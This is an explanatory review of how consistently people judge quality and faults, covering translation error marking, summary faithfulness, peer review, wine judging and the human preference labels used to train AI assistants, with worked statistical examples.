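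Annotators sometimes disagree only about where an error begins and ends. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, had two annotators mark errors in 100 sentences from each of three English-to-Croatian systems. In one sentence, both saw a problem with the word order but highlighted different words. To avoid counting such cases as disagreement, Klubička and colleagues checked only whether both annotators had marked the same type of error somewhere in a sentence. Agreement (kappa) was .64 on whether a sentence had any error and .51 for all the specific error types combined.

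Agreement also varied greatly between error types: .72 for words left untranslated, .53 for mistranslations, .37 for omissions and 0 for spelling. Omissions are harder to see than untranslated words because they leave no visible trace in the translation. The zero for spelling means little, since the annotators marked only a handful of spelling errors. The two annotators sometimes discussed difficult sentences, so the kappas may be somewhat too high.

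The two annotators' agreement on whether a sentence had any error fell as the systems improved. Kappa was .80 for the worst system, .67 for the next and .51 for the best, which made less than half as many errors as the worst. Klubička and colleagues suspect that a better system's errors are less clear-cut. If so, marking errors will become less reliable as AI systems stop making obvious mistakes. Still, both annotators ranked the three systems in the same order, even though one marked 771 errors and the other 595.

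Rankings of systems are more stable than judgements of single segments because they average over many segments. If an annotator prefers the better system's translation 58% of the time, and judgements of different segments are independent, the better system wins a majority of 200 segments about 99% of the time. Averaging works for choices and ratings as well as for error marks, so a reliable ranking isn't evidence that people agree about the individual errors. Ranking systems of similar quality can take many more judgements. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing their full rankings closely (a Kendall's tau of .9) would take 951 MQM judgements per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

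### Missed errors and disputed errors

Riley and colleagues' reviews separate errors that an annotator overlooked from errors that annotators disagree about. Reviewers check the faults already marked and add any that were missed.

| What reviewers did, as a share of the existing marks | Own marks | A colleague's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
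| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| Added new marks | 30–41% | 55–59% |

Annotators who checked their own work deleted about a tenth of their marks and added three or four times as many new ones. They were fairly consistent about errors they had already marked, but they had missed many others the first time. *BMJ* referees also missed many errors, finding only 29% of the major ones planted in a manuscript. Reviewers rejected between a fifth and a quarter of a colleague's marks outright, so they also disagreed about what counts as an error.

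Reviewers might also accept marks just because they are there. To test this, Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document per language pair. Each labelled as a major error one or two words that none of the three original annotators had marked. Reviewers deleted 82% of the false marks in the Chinese-to-English document and 71% in the English-to-German one, and left 13% and 25% unchanged. One reviewer kept 79%. Most reviewers could tell real errors from invented ones reasonably well, but anyone who asks reviewers to confirm faults should include some false ones to identify those who accept nearly everything.

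In a second version of the experiment, reviewers started with marks from AI systems. They kept only about 48% of these unchanged and added 1.7 to 2 new marks for every existing one. In almost every comparison, the resulting marks still matched carefully reviewed human marks slightly better than marks made from scratch did. Reviewing took no more time than marking from scratch.

### Repeating a judgement of audio description

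Audio description is narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had one professional judge Italian descriptions and another judge German ones. AI systems wrote some of the descriptions and people wrote the others. The professionals gave each description one to five stars and tagged its errors from a list of 24 types. They judged 90 descriptions twice without knowing who or what had written them.

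The overall star ratings were more consistent than the error tags. Kappa for the stars was .72 in Italian and .80 in German. For the tags, the average overlap between the first and second judgement (the number of tags in common divided by the number of different tags used) was .53 in Italian and .56 in German. Kappas for individual tags allow a more direct comparison, and every tag common enough to analyse had a lower kappa than the overall rating in the same language.

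| Error tag | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing copied from English | .66 | – |
| Action attributed to the wrong person | .63 | – |
| Wrong object | – | .63 |
| Ungrammatical or not fluent | .56 | – |
| Wrong action | .26 | .45 |
| Wrong character | .28 | .32 |
| Unrelated content | .31 | – |
| Bad description of a character | .29 | – |
| Missing name | .19 | – |
| Confusing gap since the previous description | – | .04 |

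These figures compare each professional only with their own earlier tags, so they don't measure how well two people would agree. But two people are unlikely to agree often about tags that neither can apply consistently. The German professional tagged eight confusing gaps in each of the two rounds, and only one gap was tagged both times.

Rios and colleagues attribute the differences between tags to how subjective they are. This fits the low kappa for confusing gaps and the fairly high one for English phrasing, but "wrong action" and "wrong character" also have low kappas, even though they are concrete tags. Whether a man in a film is walking or running, for example, is usually a matter of fact. The German professional tagged 21 wrong actions the first time and 12 the second, with 9 in common, so oversights probably explain much of the inconsistency. To notice a wrong action, unlike awkward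 phrasing, an evaluator has to compare the description with the film.

The star ratings also had some advantages over the tags. The human descriptions scored far higher than the AI systems' (in German, an average of 4.1 stars against 2.0 and 2.4), and such large differences make ratings easier to repeat. Most tags were rare, which tends to lower kappa. Even so, these professionals repeated their overall ratings more consistently than their lists of faults.

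### Judging a summary clause by clause

Dividing a text into small pieces and asking annotators about each one can spare them from searching for errors. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three annotators rated how faithful each whole summary was to its source, and three judged whether each clause was faithful. In the second case, a summary's score was the percentage of its clauses judged faithful. The table shows how much the three annotators' scores typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

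| Summaries | Rated as a whole | Judged clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

This looks like strong support for specific questions, but a smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean better agreement. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses and each annotator calls a clause faithful 80% of the time, completely at random. The standard deviation of their scores would be

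100 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 8 points

which is about the same as in the right-hand column. These annotators would agree on individual clauses no more often than chance predicts, but averaging 25 answers would still give them similar scores. The story ratings also came from an earlier study with different annotators.

Krishna and colleagues have evidence that the clause scores contain useful information. For the biomedical summaries, they checked how much the correlation between human scores and automatic quality measures depended on the choice of annotators. The uncertainty in that correlation was .15 with clause scores and .35 with overall ratings. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

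The better evidence comes from a separate test with known answers. Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses in story summaries, for example by changing a name or adding a "not", and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, and their agreement was .71 on a version of kappa for several raters. Highlighting relevant sentences in the story did not improve their performance. The task was much easier than finding errors unaided, because the annotators knew which clause to check and half of the clauses were wrong.

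### Faults or specific questions?

People in all these studies looked for faults, so the results can't show whether people agree better because a question is negative or because it is specific. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) offers a way to separate these explanations. Its annotators judged 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. With one method, ABC-Eval, they answered yes-or-no questions about 16 behaviours in each chatbot reply. Ten were faults, such as contradicting itself or ignoring what the student had just said. The others included showing empathy, using a fact correctly and asking a follow-up question.

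Annotators also judged eight general qualities, such as consistency and relevance, by rating each reply from 1 to 5, rating the whole conversation and choosing the better of two conversations. Two people independently judged 100 of the conversations. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was higher for most of the specific behaviours than for most of the general qualities, whichever of the three methods annotators used for the qualities. Ratings and choices were about equally reliable, although annotators agreed more on overall quality when they chose between two conversations than when they rated one. Annotators had to pass a training session with feedback before judging the behaviours, which may partly explain the higher agreement on them.

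The specific questions also revealed more differences between chatbots. Counting self-contradictions showed a statistically significant difference in five of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots, while rating consistency showed one in only two. Specific questions about behaviours other than faults had this advantage too. The six behaviours of this kind separated 4.0 pairs on average, compared with 2.9 for the ten faults. These averages depend partly on how the four chatbots happened to differ, but they give no reason to prefer questions about faults.

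For yes-or-no questions, chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is the same for both answers, as it was for referees who could only accept or reject. "Is this clause faithful to the story?" and "Does this clause contain an error?" should therefore give the same kappa if people answer them consistently, although the wording might affect how carefully people look or how readily they object.

A question's specificity predicts agreement better than whether it asks about faults, but specificity alone doesn't ensure high agreement. A "wrong action" tag is specific, but the annotator still has to search a film clip for anything that might qualify. Agreement was highest when the question was narrow and annotators knew exactly where to look, as with Krishna's altered clauses. Even then, there may be no advantage over well-trained general judgement, since clinical examiners' checklists were only about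 as reliable as their overall ratings.

Specific questions also take longer to answer. Checking a conversation for Finch and colleagues' final set of behaviours took about 15 minutes, compared with less than 3 minutes to rate it on all eight general qualities. Five people could rate the whole conversation in the same total time. Their average rating would be much more reliable than a single rating, although it wouldn't identify which replies were at fault.

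## Why would one kind of judgement be more consistent than another?

Whether evaluators are asked about faults or merit explains little of the variation in how often they agree. Pathologists who answered the same question about every sample matched the specialists' diagnosis for 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of atypia cases. Several other differences between judgements could explain results like this, and more than one may contribute.

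### The distance between two items

People agree more easily on which of two things is better when one is much better. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952, makes this precise. It gives every item a strength on a common scale, and the probability that a rater prefers the stronger of two items depends only on the gap Δ between their strengths:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Two raters who choose independently agree if both prefer the stronger item, which has probability *p*², or if both prefer the weaker one, which has probability (1 − *p*)²:

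agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If the gap is 1, *p* is .73 and agreement is .73² + .27², or about 61%.

| Gap between the items | One rater prefers the stronger | Two raters agree | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | .06 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | .21 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | .58 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | .82 |

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) points out that choices between close items are nearly coin flips in this model. Even if all raters want exactly the same thing, the model predicts that they will agree on items one unit apart about as much as reviewers did when ranking pairs of conference papers, and as experts did when comparing GPT-4's translations with a professional's.

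Some direct evidence supports the model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked AI-written reports that answered research questions. Two experts agreed 55% of the time when comparing the two best systems, and 73% when comparing the best with the worst. Each figure probably comes from only a few dozen comparisons, and it counted as disagreement if only one of the two experts called a tie.

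In larger datasets, people and AI judges also agree more often when the options they compare are further apart in quality. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems reconstruct scientific figures, an automated judge's preference matched the human one 47% of the time when its scores for the two figures were less than 2 points apart. They matched 58% of the time for gaps of 2 to 5 points and about 80% of the time for larger gaps. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference between the two chatbots' win rates grew.

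Brocai and Becker measured the gap between school texts separately, using teachers' judgements of how easy they were to understand. They then had six AI models compare each pair of texts twice, once in each order. Every model was more consistent when the texts were far apart. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave the same answer both times for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. As far as Brocai and Becker know, nobody has systematically studied how closely disagreement between people is related to the gap.

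Distance can't be the whole explanation, because raters also have lasting differences in taste. For *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, seven people compared videos in 750 pairs. Two people agreed 67% of the time on average, but one person who did the whole task twice made the same choice 90% of the time. In the simple model, a person repeating a choice should be no more consistent than two different people. If the others were as consistent as the one who repeated the task, two people would have the same underlying preference for about 71% of the pairs and opposite preferences for the rest. About two thirds of the disagreement would then come from lasting differences. (This somewhat overstates their role if the person remembered earlier choices.)

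### The distance from a pass mark

The same reasoning applies to pass or fail verdicts, with a pass mark in place of the second item. If the probability of a pass follows the same curve, two teachers agree 53% of the time on an essay half a unit above or below the pass mark, and 91% of the time on one three units above or below it.

Suppose three essays have strengths of −3, 1.5 and 2, and the pass mark is 0. Two teachers agree 91% of the time on whether the worst essay passes, but only 53% of the time on which of the two good essays is better. But they agree 99% of the time when they rank the worst essay against the best, so the first two figures don't show that teachers are more reliable at spotting failures than at ranking. If two terrible essays were also half a unit apart, the teachers would agree on which is worse only 53% of the time.

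Differences in the size of the quality gap could explain much of the claim that evaluators are more reliable at spotting failures than at ranking quality. Gross failures are far below any reasonable pass mark, while the good drafts that people have to rank tend to be close in quality. A study that compares verdicts on gross failures with rankings of good drafts will find more agreement on the failures, even if raters judge good and bad work equally well.

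The pathologists' results fit this explanation, since they did well at both ends of the scale and had the most trouble in between. At NeurIPS, nearly half the survey answers about conflicting decisions described the paper as borderline. Agreement on whether a translation contained any error also fell as the systems improved, as one would expect if the remaining errors were less clear-cut.

The position of the line matters too. Gallo and colleagues set theirs near the top of the scale, so poor applications could be much further from it than excellent ones. If a funder set the line near the bottom, the excellent applications would be the ones further away.

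### Weighing qualities against each other

To judge overall merit, raters have to weigh different qualities against each other. Suppose two teachers agree that one essay deserves 9 out of 10 for evidence and 5 for style, and that another deserves 6 for evidence and 9 for style. If the first teacher gives evidence 70% of the weight and style 30%, the essays score 7.8 and 6.9. If the second gives evidence 40% and style 60%, the essays score 6.6 and 7.8. The teachers rank the essays in opposite orders even though they agree on the scores for evidence and style.

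*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) calls this problem *commensuration bias*, following Lee. It proposes using all of a conference's reviews to learn one rule for converting scores on separate criteria into an overall score, then replacing each reviewer's overall score with the one the rule gives. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses such a rule to measure the bias as the difference between a reviewer's overall rating and the rating the rule gives for the same criterion scores. Programme chairs have already asked area chairs to pay closer attention to reviews where this difference is large.

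A single rule would work less well if reviewers don't use fixed weights. *How do referees integrate evaluation criteria into their overall judgment?* (Hug, 2024) describes a possible "case-by-case" style, in which referees use many different criteria and weight them differently from one proposal to the next. Novelty, for example, might matter a great deal for one proposal and hardly at all for another.

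Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's overall preferences most closely followed that expert's own judgements of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. Overall preferences were also a poor guide to any single quality. Experts' choices of the better report overall matched an AI judge's comparison of coverage only 25% of the time, compared with 58% for the same experts' ratings of coverage itself.

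Grant reviewers also differ in lasting ways. Schmaling and Gallo had some reviewers rescore invented proposals two weeks later. Since everyone scored the same text, the intraclass correlation between the two rounds measures how much of the variation between reviewers persisted. For overall scores, it was .61 for the flawless proposal and .62 for the one with both a risky approach and a risky investigator. So about three fifths of the disagreement on those two proposals reflected stable differences between reviewers, though some of these may be differences in general strictness. The correlation for the proposal with only a risky approach was .00, but just 26 people scored it twice.

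Weights don't matter when one item is worse in every respect. An essay that gets 3 for evidence and 3 for style, lower than the others on both, comes last whatever weights the teachers use. A fatal fault can also make weights irrelevant. If both teachers fail any plagiarised essay, they can agree to fail one without agreeing on how much style is worth. But a virtue can be decisive too. A prize for the first proof of a theorem goes to whoever proved it first, however clumsy the writing. People also have to agree on which faults are fatal, and the NeurIPS committees sometimes didn't.

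Referees at *SciPost Physics* agreed little better on validity, significance or originality than journal referees usually do on whole manuscripts. If disagreement came mainly from how people weigh such qualities, they would agree much better on each one than on overall merit. The referees seem to have disagreed about each quality before they had to weigh anything. Alternatively, some may have reached an overall verdict first and adjusted the separate scores to match, as Mahoney's referees seem to have done.

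### Criteria that say what counts

A specific criterion removes one source of disagreement, because raters don't have to define for themselves what they are looking for. This works for strengths as well as faults, as with Finch and colleagues' chatbot behaviours. For example, Oxman's judges agreed well on whether a review article reported its search methods, which is a strength.

Specific criteria also improve agreement partly because they leave few borderline cases. A review article, for example, usually either describes how its authors searched for studies or doesn't. Raters start to disagree again when a criterion depends on something that varies by degree, as the lung radiologists did over nodule size even though they had an exact limit.

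A clear definition also doesn't help people who don't know enough to apply it or who don't check whether it is met. This may be why referees for *Social Work Research* couldn't agree on whether a manuscript's statistics were correct.

### Searching for faults

Fault finding has two steps, noticing a fault and deciding that it counts, while fault confirmation has only the second. Suppose each of two reviewers notices a fault 60% of the time and decides that it counts 80% of the time after noticing it. Each then reports 48% of the faults. By the overlap formula for two referees, both report .48 / 1.52, or 32%, of the faults that either reports. If an editor points out every fault, both accept .80 / 1.20, or 67%, of the faults that either accepts.

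The two steps matter to different degrees in different fields. Many of the developers who missed the SQL injection could recognise the fault but had not noticed it, while the lung radiologists mostly disagreed about spots they could all see. The translators who reviewed each other's error marks had both problems.

Comparing two items doesn't require a complete list of their faults, so it avoids some of the disagreement that comes from searching for them. But someone who misses a false statement may prefer the answer that contains it. People can also disagree when they search for strengths, as the mock NIH reviewers did in their written evaluations. Fault finding may therefore be less consistent because it requires a search, rather than because faults are negative.

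### How much evidence counts as a fault

Raters also differ in how readily they call something a fault. *Signal detection theory* separates this readiness from the ability to tell faults from acceptable work. Suppose each passage in an essay seems wrong to a teacher to some degree, averaging 0 for correct passages and 2 for errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The difference between the averages, called *d*′, measures how well the teacher can tell errors from correct passages. The teacher marks any passage that seems wrong beyond some threshold.

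| | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked | 93% | 69% |
| Correct passages marked | 31% | 7% |

Even if two teachers with these thresholds have the same impression of every passage, they disagree on 24% of passages. If half the passages contain errors, their kappa is only .54. Yet they would rank the passages identically from most to least suspicious, so in this case ranking is more consistent than listing faults.

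Researchers can calculate *d*′ from the share of faults that people flag and the share of acceptable items that they flag wrongly:

*d*′ = z(faults flagged) − z(acceptable items flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the early-career reviewers who used the COBPeer checklist, *d*′ was about 2.9 for trial registration, where they flagged 89% of inadequate manuscripts and 5% of adequate ones. It was only about 0.5 for the reporting of harms, where they flagged 97% of inadequate manuscripts and 92% of adequate ones, so their high recall came almost entirely from a low threshold for flagging.

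Different thresholds could explain many of the large differences between raters, such as in how often radiologists recommended biopsies and how many corrections Bryant and Ng's annotators made. The same person's threshold can also rise when faults are rare. Shared guidelines and practice can bring thresholds closer together, which may be one reason training improves agreement so much.

Ratings have several thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings were closer to the group's when they compared items in pairs (correlations of .78 to .92) than when they rated them (.71 to .87).

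Comparisons still involve a threshold when annotators can call a tie, because they have to decide which differences are too small to matter. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one annotator never called a tie and another did so for about a quarter of the pairs. Annotators who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

### Is bad stronger than good?

In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on emotions, relationships, learning and first impressions, and concluded that bad things affect people more than good ones do. People say that losing $50 would upset them more than gaining $50 would please them. In one study, people tended to feel worse the day after a bad day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next.

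This claim is about how strongly things affect people, and a stronger effect can raise or lower agreement. If two teachers both notice a contradiction in an essay and care a lot about it, both will give it a low mark. But if only one notices, the more that teacher cares, the further apart their marks will be. A penalty of four marks instead of two would double the gap.

Baumeister and colleagues describe an experiment that is more relevant to reliability. Researchers filmed people's faces as they smelled various odours, and raters tried to identify the kind of odour from the films. Raters were most accurate for unpleasant odours and least accurate for pleasant ones. This was partly because they saw more movement in the faces of people smelling something unpleasant, so they had clearer evidence for those odours.

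Some researchers doubt that negative things have a general advantage. Corns (2018) argues in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* that psychologists should reject the principle of a negativity bias. In *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues (2026) accept that people often devote more effort to bad things, but note that the reason is still disputed and that people classify positive things faster.

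One rival explanation is that good things are more alike than bad things. In *Why good is more alike than bad*, Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017) attribute this to good qualities usually being moderate. A room can be too hot or too cold, with comfortable temperatures in between, so two comfortable rooms have similar temperatures but two uncomfortable ones may not. According to *Is good more alike than bad?*, people use positive words more often but have a more varied vocabulary for negative things. Alves found in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity* (2016) that people consider those they like more similar to each other than those they dislike.

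An essay can be too long or too short, but some qualities, such as accuracy, have only one bad extreme. Freyer and colleagues show that good things can still be more alike than bad ones if each is only as good as its worst quality. They call this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. By this principle, a good essay has to be accurate, clear and relevant, while a bad essay can fail in any of these ways. If strong points can make up for weak ones, good essays need not be more alike than bad ones.

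If good things are more alike than bad ones, they are harder to rank. This could be why the NIH reviewers in Erosheva and colleagues' data distinguished better among weak proposals than among strong ones. But the variety of bad things could also make lists of faults less consistent, since reviewers have more kinds of problem to look for and can object to the same paper for unrelated reasons. So this variety could help people agree that something is bad while making them disagree about what is wrong with it.

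### Wine judges

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested directly whether people are more consistent about what they dislike. From 2005 to 2008, Hodgson tested between 65 and 70 judges a year, giving each panel of four expert judges 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of judges kept their scores for the three samples within a single medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges tended to be more consistent about wines they disliked than those they liked.

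Distance from the medal cutoffs could also produce this result. A wine with an obvious fault, such as the musty smell of a tainted cork, is far below any medal, while a good wine may be close to the line between silver and gold. If the competition also had several medals for good wines but only one category for the rest, a judge's score for a bad wine could vary a lot without leaving its category.

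Hodgson also measured whether judges agreed with themselves. Two judges could each reject the same wines every time and still reject different ones.

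## How consistent and how accurate are the human labels used to train AI assistants?

To produce training data, AI companies ask some labellers to choose the better of two answers and others to mark what is wrong with a single answer. Most of the evidence is about how often labellers agree rather than whether they are right.

### Comparing answers

Labellers agree on roughly three quarters of their comparisons. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), pairs of labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time, and pairs of researchers did so 73% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who hadn't had to pass a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

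Two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so these figures fall to between .44 and .55 after correction for chance. Agreement was no higher in the 2026 studies of AI-written research reports and AI-generated videos, where two people agreed between 55% and 73% of the time.

Agreement also depends on how far apart the two items are in quality. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a weaker model's summary and one written by a person. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to quality gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1. When the researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that gain may come from correcting oversights, but discussion also brought members of each mock NIH panel closer together, even though different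 panels reached different judgments.

Labellers can be right most of the time even when agreement is only 72%. Suppose one summary in each pair is better, and each person picks it with the same probability, independently of everyone else. Researchers who agree 73% of the time must be right about 84% of the time, because .84² + .16² = .73. By the same reasoning, labellers are right about 83% of the time. The majority choice of three labellers would be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher's choice only 79% of the time, because researchers also make mistakes. The actual figure was 77%, up from 72% for a single labeller. A small rise in agreement can therefore reflect a much larger rise in accuracy.

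This calculation defines the better summary as the one people tend to prefer, so it can't detect a mistake that most people share. InstructGPT's labellers shared most of their preferences. OpenAI split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other, and the choices of labellers in the group left out 69.6% of the time.

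### Why people prefer different answers

Labellers disagree for several reasons, and a single round of labels can't show which reason applies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that the usual training method assumes each labeller has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the truth when labellers disagree. In practice, some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that the task helped create, and some reflect no preference.

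Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A over answer B. Perhaps 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Or perhaps nobody cares, and each person picks A with a probability of 60% because it is slightly longer. Two labellers agree 52% of the time in both cases (.6² + .4²). A reward model that fits the labels exactly gives A the same advantage in both cases:

ln(.6 / .4) = 0.41

The difference between people with firm preferences and people with none appears only when they repeat the task. Those with firm preferences make the same choice every time, while the others repeat their choice 52% of the time.

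People can have firm but different preferences for good reasons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values among these reasons, and argues that fitting a single reward model to everyone's labels can reduce several acceptable answers to one target. For example, a cautious answer about medication may suit a worried parent but irritate a nurse.

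Labels can also vary for reasons that have little to do with what people value. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between labellers, such as background, from changes in one labeller's judgement under particular working conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions fatigue and the design of the labelling interface, and recommends periodic audits because labels can drift over time.

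Instructions can also change which answer a labeller prefers. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. A labeller who followed the instructions correctly could therefore prefer one answer to a harmful request during training and a different answer to the same request during evaluation.

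Some preferences form only when people see the answers. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, raters decided whether Sparrow's next reply needed evidence from the internet before they saw the reply. In 7% of cases, they wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. After reading those replies, they changed their minds 51% of the time.

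Developers lose most of this information if they keep only an average. Five ratings of 3 have the same mean as ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, but only the second set suggests that people want different things. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the developers of HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first released only the mean of the annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. It also warns that a forced choice between two answers hides ties, where the annotator has no preference.

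### Labelling faults

Sparrow's developers ran one of the few direct tests of whether raters agree more when asked about specific faults. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Two raters independently judged each conversation against every rule in a list of specific rules, such as not giving financial advice and not claiming to have a body. Two raters also judged each conversation against one general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful".

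The researchers merged the answers about specific harm rules into a single judgement of whether the conversation broke any of them. Krippendorff's alpha was .53 for this judgement and .37 for the general rule. Both questions ask about faults, so the gap can't come from asking about faults instead of merit. The gap supports the idea that specific criteria help because raters don't have to decide for themselves what counts as a fault.

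The comparison has a weakness. Each rater judged at most five rules per conversation, so the merged judgement must have combined answers from several people, while each judgement on the general rule came from one person. Agreement also varied a lot between specific rules. It was lower for some than for the general rule, and it was low for subtle ones, such as the rule against microaggressions.

A list of specific rules can also miss harms. When people tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. This makes Cheng's proposal to build up acceptable behaviour from prohibitions harder to carry out, since someone has to notice which prohibitions are missing.

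OpenAI had a similar experience with a general question. It first asked InstructGPT's labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful". This required them to speculate about how someone would use the answer, so OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) collected more exact labels. Workers compared an AI system's answers with passages from Wikipedia and highlighted three kinds of fault. Two workers independently labeled each of 300 answers. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause contained irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a wrong or unverifiable fact, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was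 missing information.

These percentages also need correcting for chance. Workers judged 75% of answers incomplete, so chance agreement is 62.5% (.75² + .25²) and corrected agreement is .60. The researchers' counts of faulty clauses and sentences imply corrected agreement of about .66 for irrelevant or repeated text and at most .82 for facts.

In the more recent *PragReST* (2026), three people sorted wrong answers to questions about implied meaning into overlapping types of error. On average, pairs of them agreed on 84% of the yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of .63.

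| Judgement | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparing answers** | | |
| Better of two summaries | 72% | .44* |
| Better answer, InstructGPT | 73–77% | .45–.55* |
| Best of three replies, Sparrow | 67% | .44 |
| **Labelling faults** | | |
| Breaks a general rule against harm | – | .37 |
| Breaks any specific rule against harm | – | .53 |
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent clause | 83% | .66* |
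| Wrong or unverifiable fact in a sentence | 92% | up to .82* |
| Information missing from an answer | 85% | .60* |
| Type of error in a wrong answer | 84% | .63 |

The starred values are calculated from the published percentages, and those for comparisons assume that each answer was equally likely to win. Sparrow's values are alphas and the rest are kappas, but the two measures are usually close when two raters judge many items. The .63 for types of error pools five categories, which can inflate the score of raters who simply know which types are common. When *PragReST* compared the AI model GPT-5.5 with the human annotators, kappa was .55 with the categories pooled but only .42 when averaged across them.

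Most of the fault labels in the table have higher agreement than the comparisons. But the people who compared answers often had to choose between outputs of similar models, which are close in quality. The workers who checked facts had the source passages and a human-written answer, and the researchers had selected 15 workers by reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification task. Differences in items and training could therefore account for much of the gap.

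The same workers also compared answers in pairs, for about the same pay per example. The researchers used comparisons instead of fault labels to train a reward model for completeness, because earlier work had found comparisons more reliable for judging a whole answer.

People agree less when they have to mark exactly where an error is. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between two people's error marks was at most .51, and it was far lower for rare types of error. A developer who wants an assistant to avoid a rare error may therefore get the least consistent labels for it.

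### Do different groups see the same harms?

Harm is a fault that people with different experiences may reasonably disagree about. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans, recruited to balance ethnic and age groups, judge the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They kept the answers of 104 after removing careless raters. Many of the conversations were attempts to provoke the chatbot, and experts rated about 60% of them as at least debatably harmful.

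Which group of raters agreed most with each other depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability. When agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed more than other groups and multiracial raters agreed less. This may be because the second measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it gives higher scores to any group whose members mostly give the same answer to everything.

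Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about possible harms. According to *GRASP* (2023), a rater's overall verdict on a conversation was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question. This rule magnifies small differences in strictness. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" 2% of the time, independently for each question, would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − .98¹⁶), compared with 15% for a rater who does so 1% of the time.

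Most datasets have only three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to reliably reveal a minority's view. If 30% of people consider a conversation unsafe, about a third of three-person panels will include nobody who objects (.7³ = .34), and only 22% will have a majority who call it unsafe.

Sparrow's alpha of .53 for specific rules may also overstate how well people in general would agree. All its raters lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had a degree, and 81% were white.

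### Do labellers agree more on poor answers?

Son and colleagues concluded that annotators agree on poor answers but often differ over good ones. They had 31 AI models answer 90 questions about Korean culture and society. Two annotators from a group of 15 scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a sample answer worth 5. The two gave the same score 52% of the time, differed by one point 31% of the time and by more 17% of the time. Agreement was highest for a score of 1 and fell steadily towards 5.

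These agreement rates aren't corrected for chance, so the pattern depends on how common each score was. If low scores were more common than high ones, in the proportions below, and annotators were equally reliable at every score, overall agreement of 52% would give a kappa of .37 for each score.

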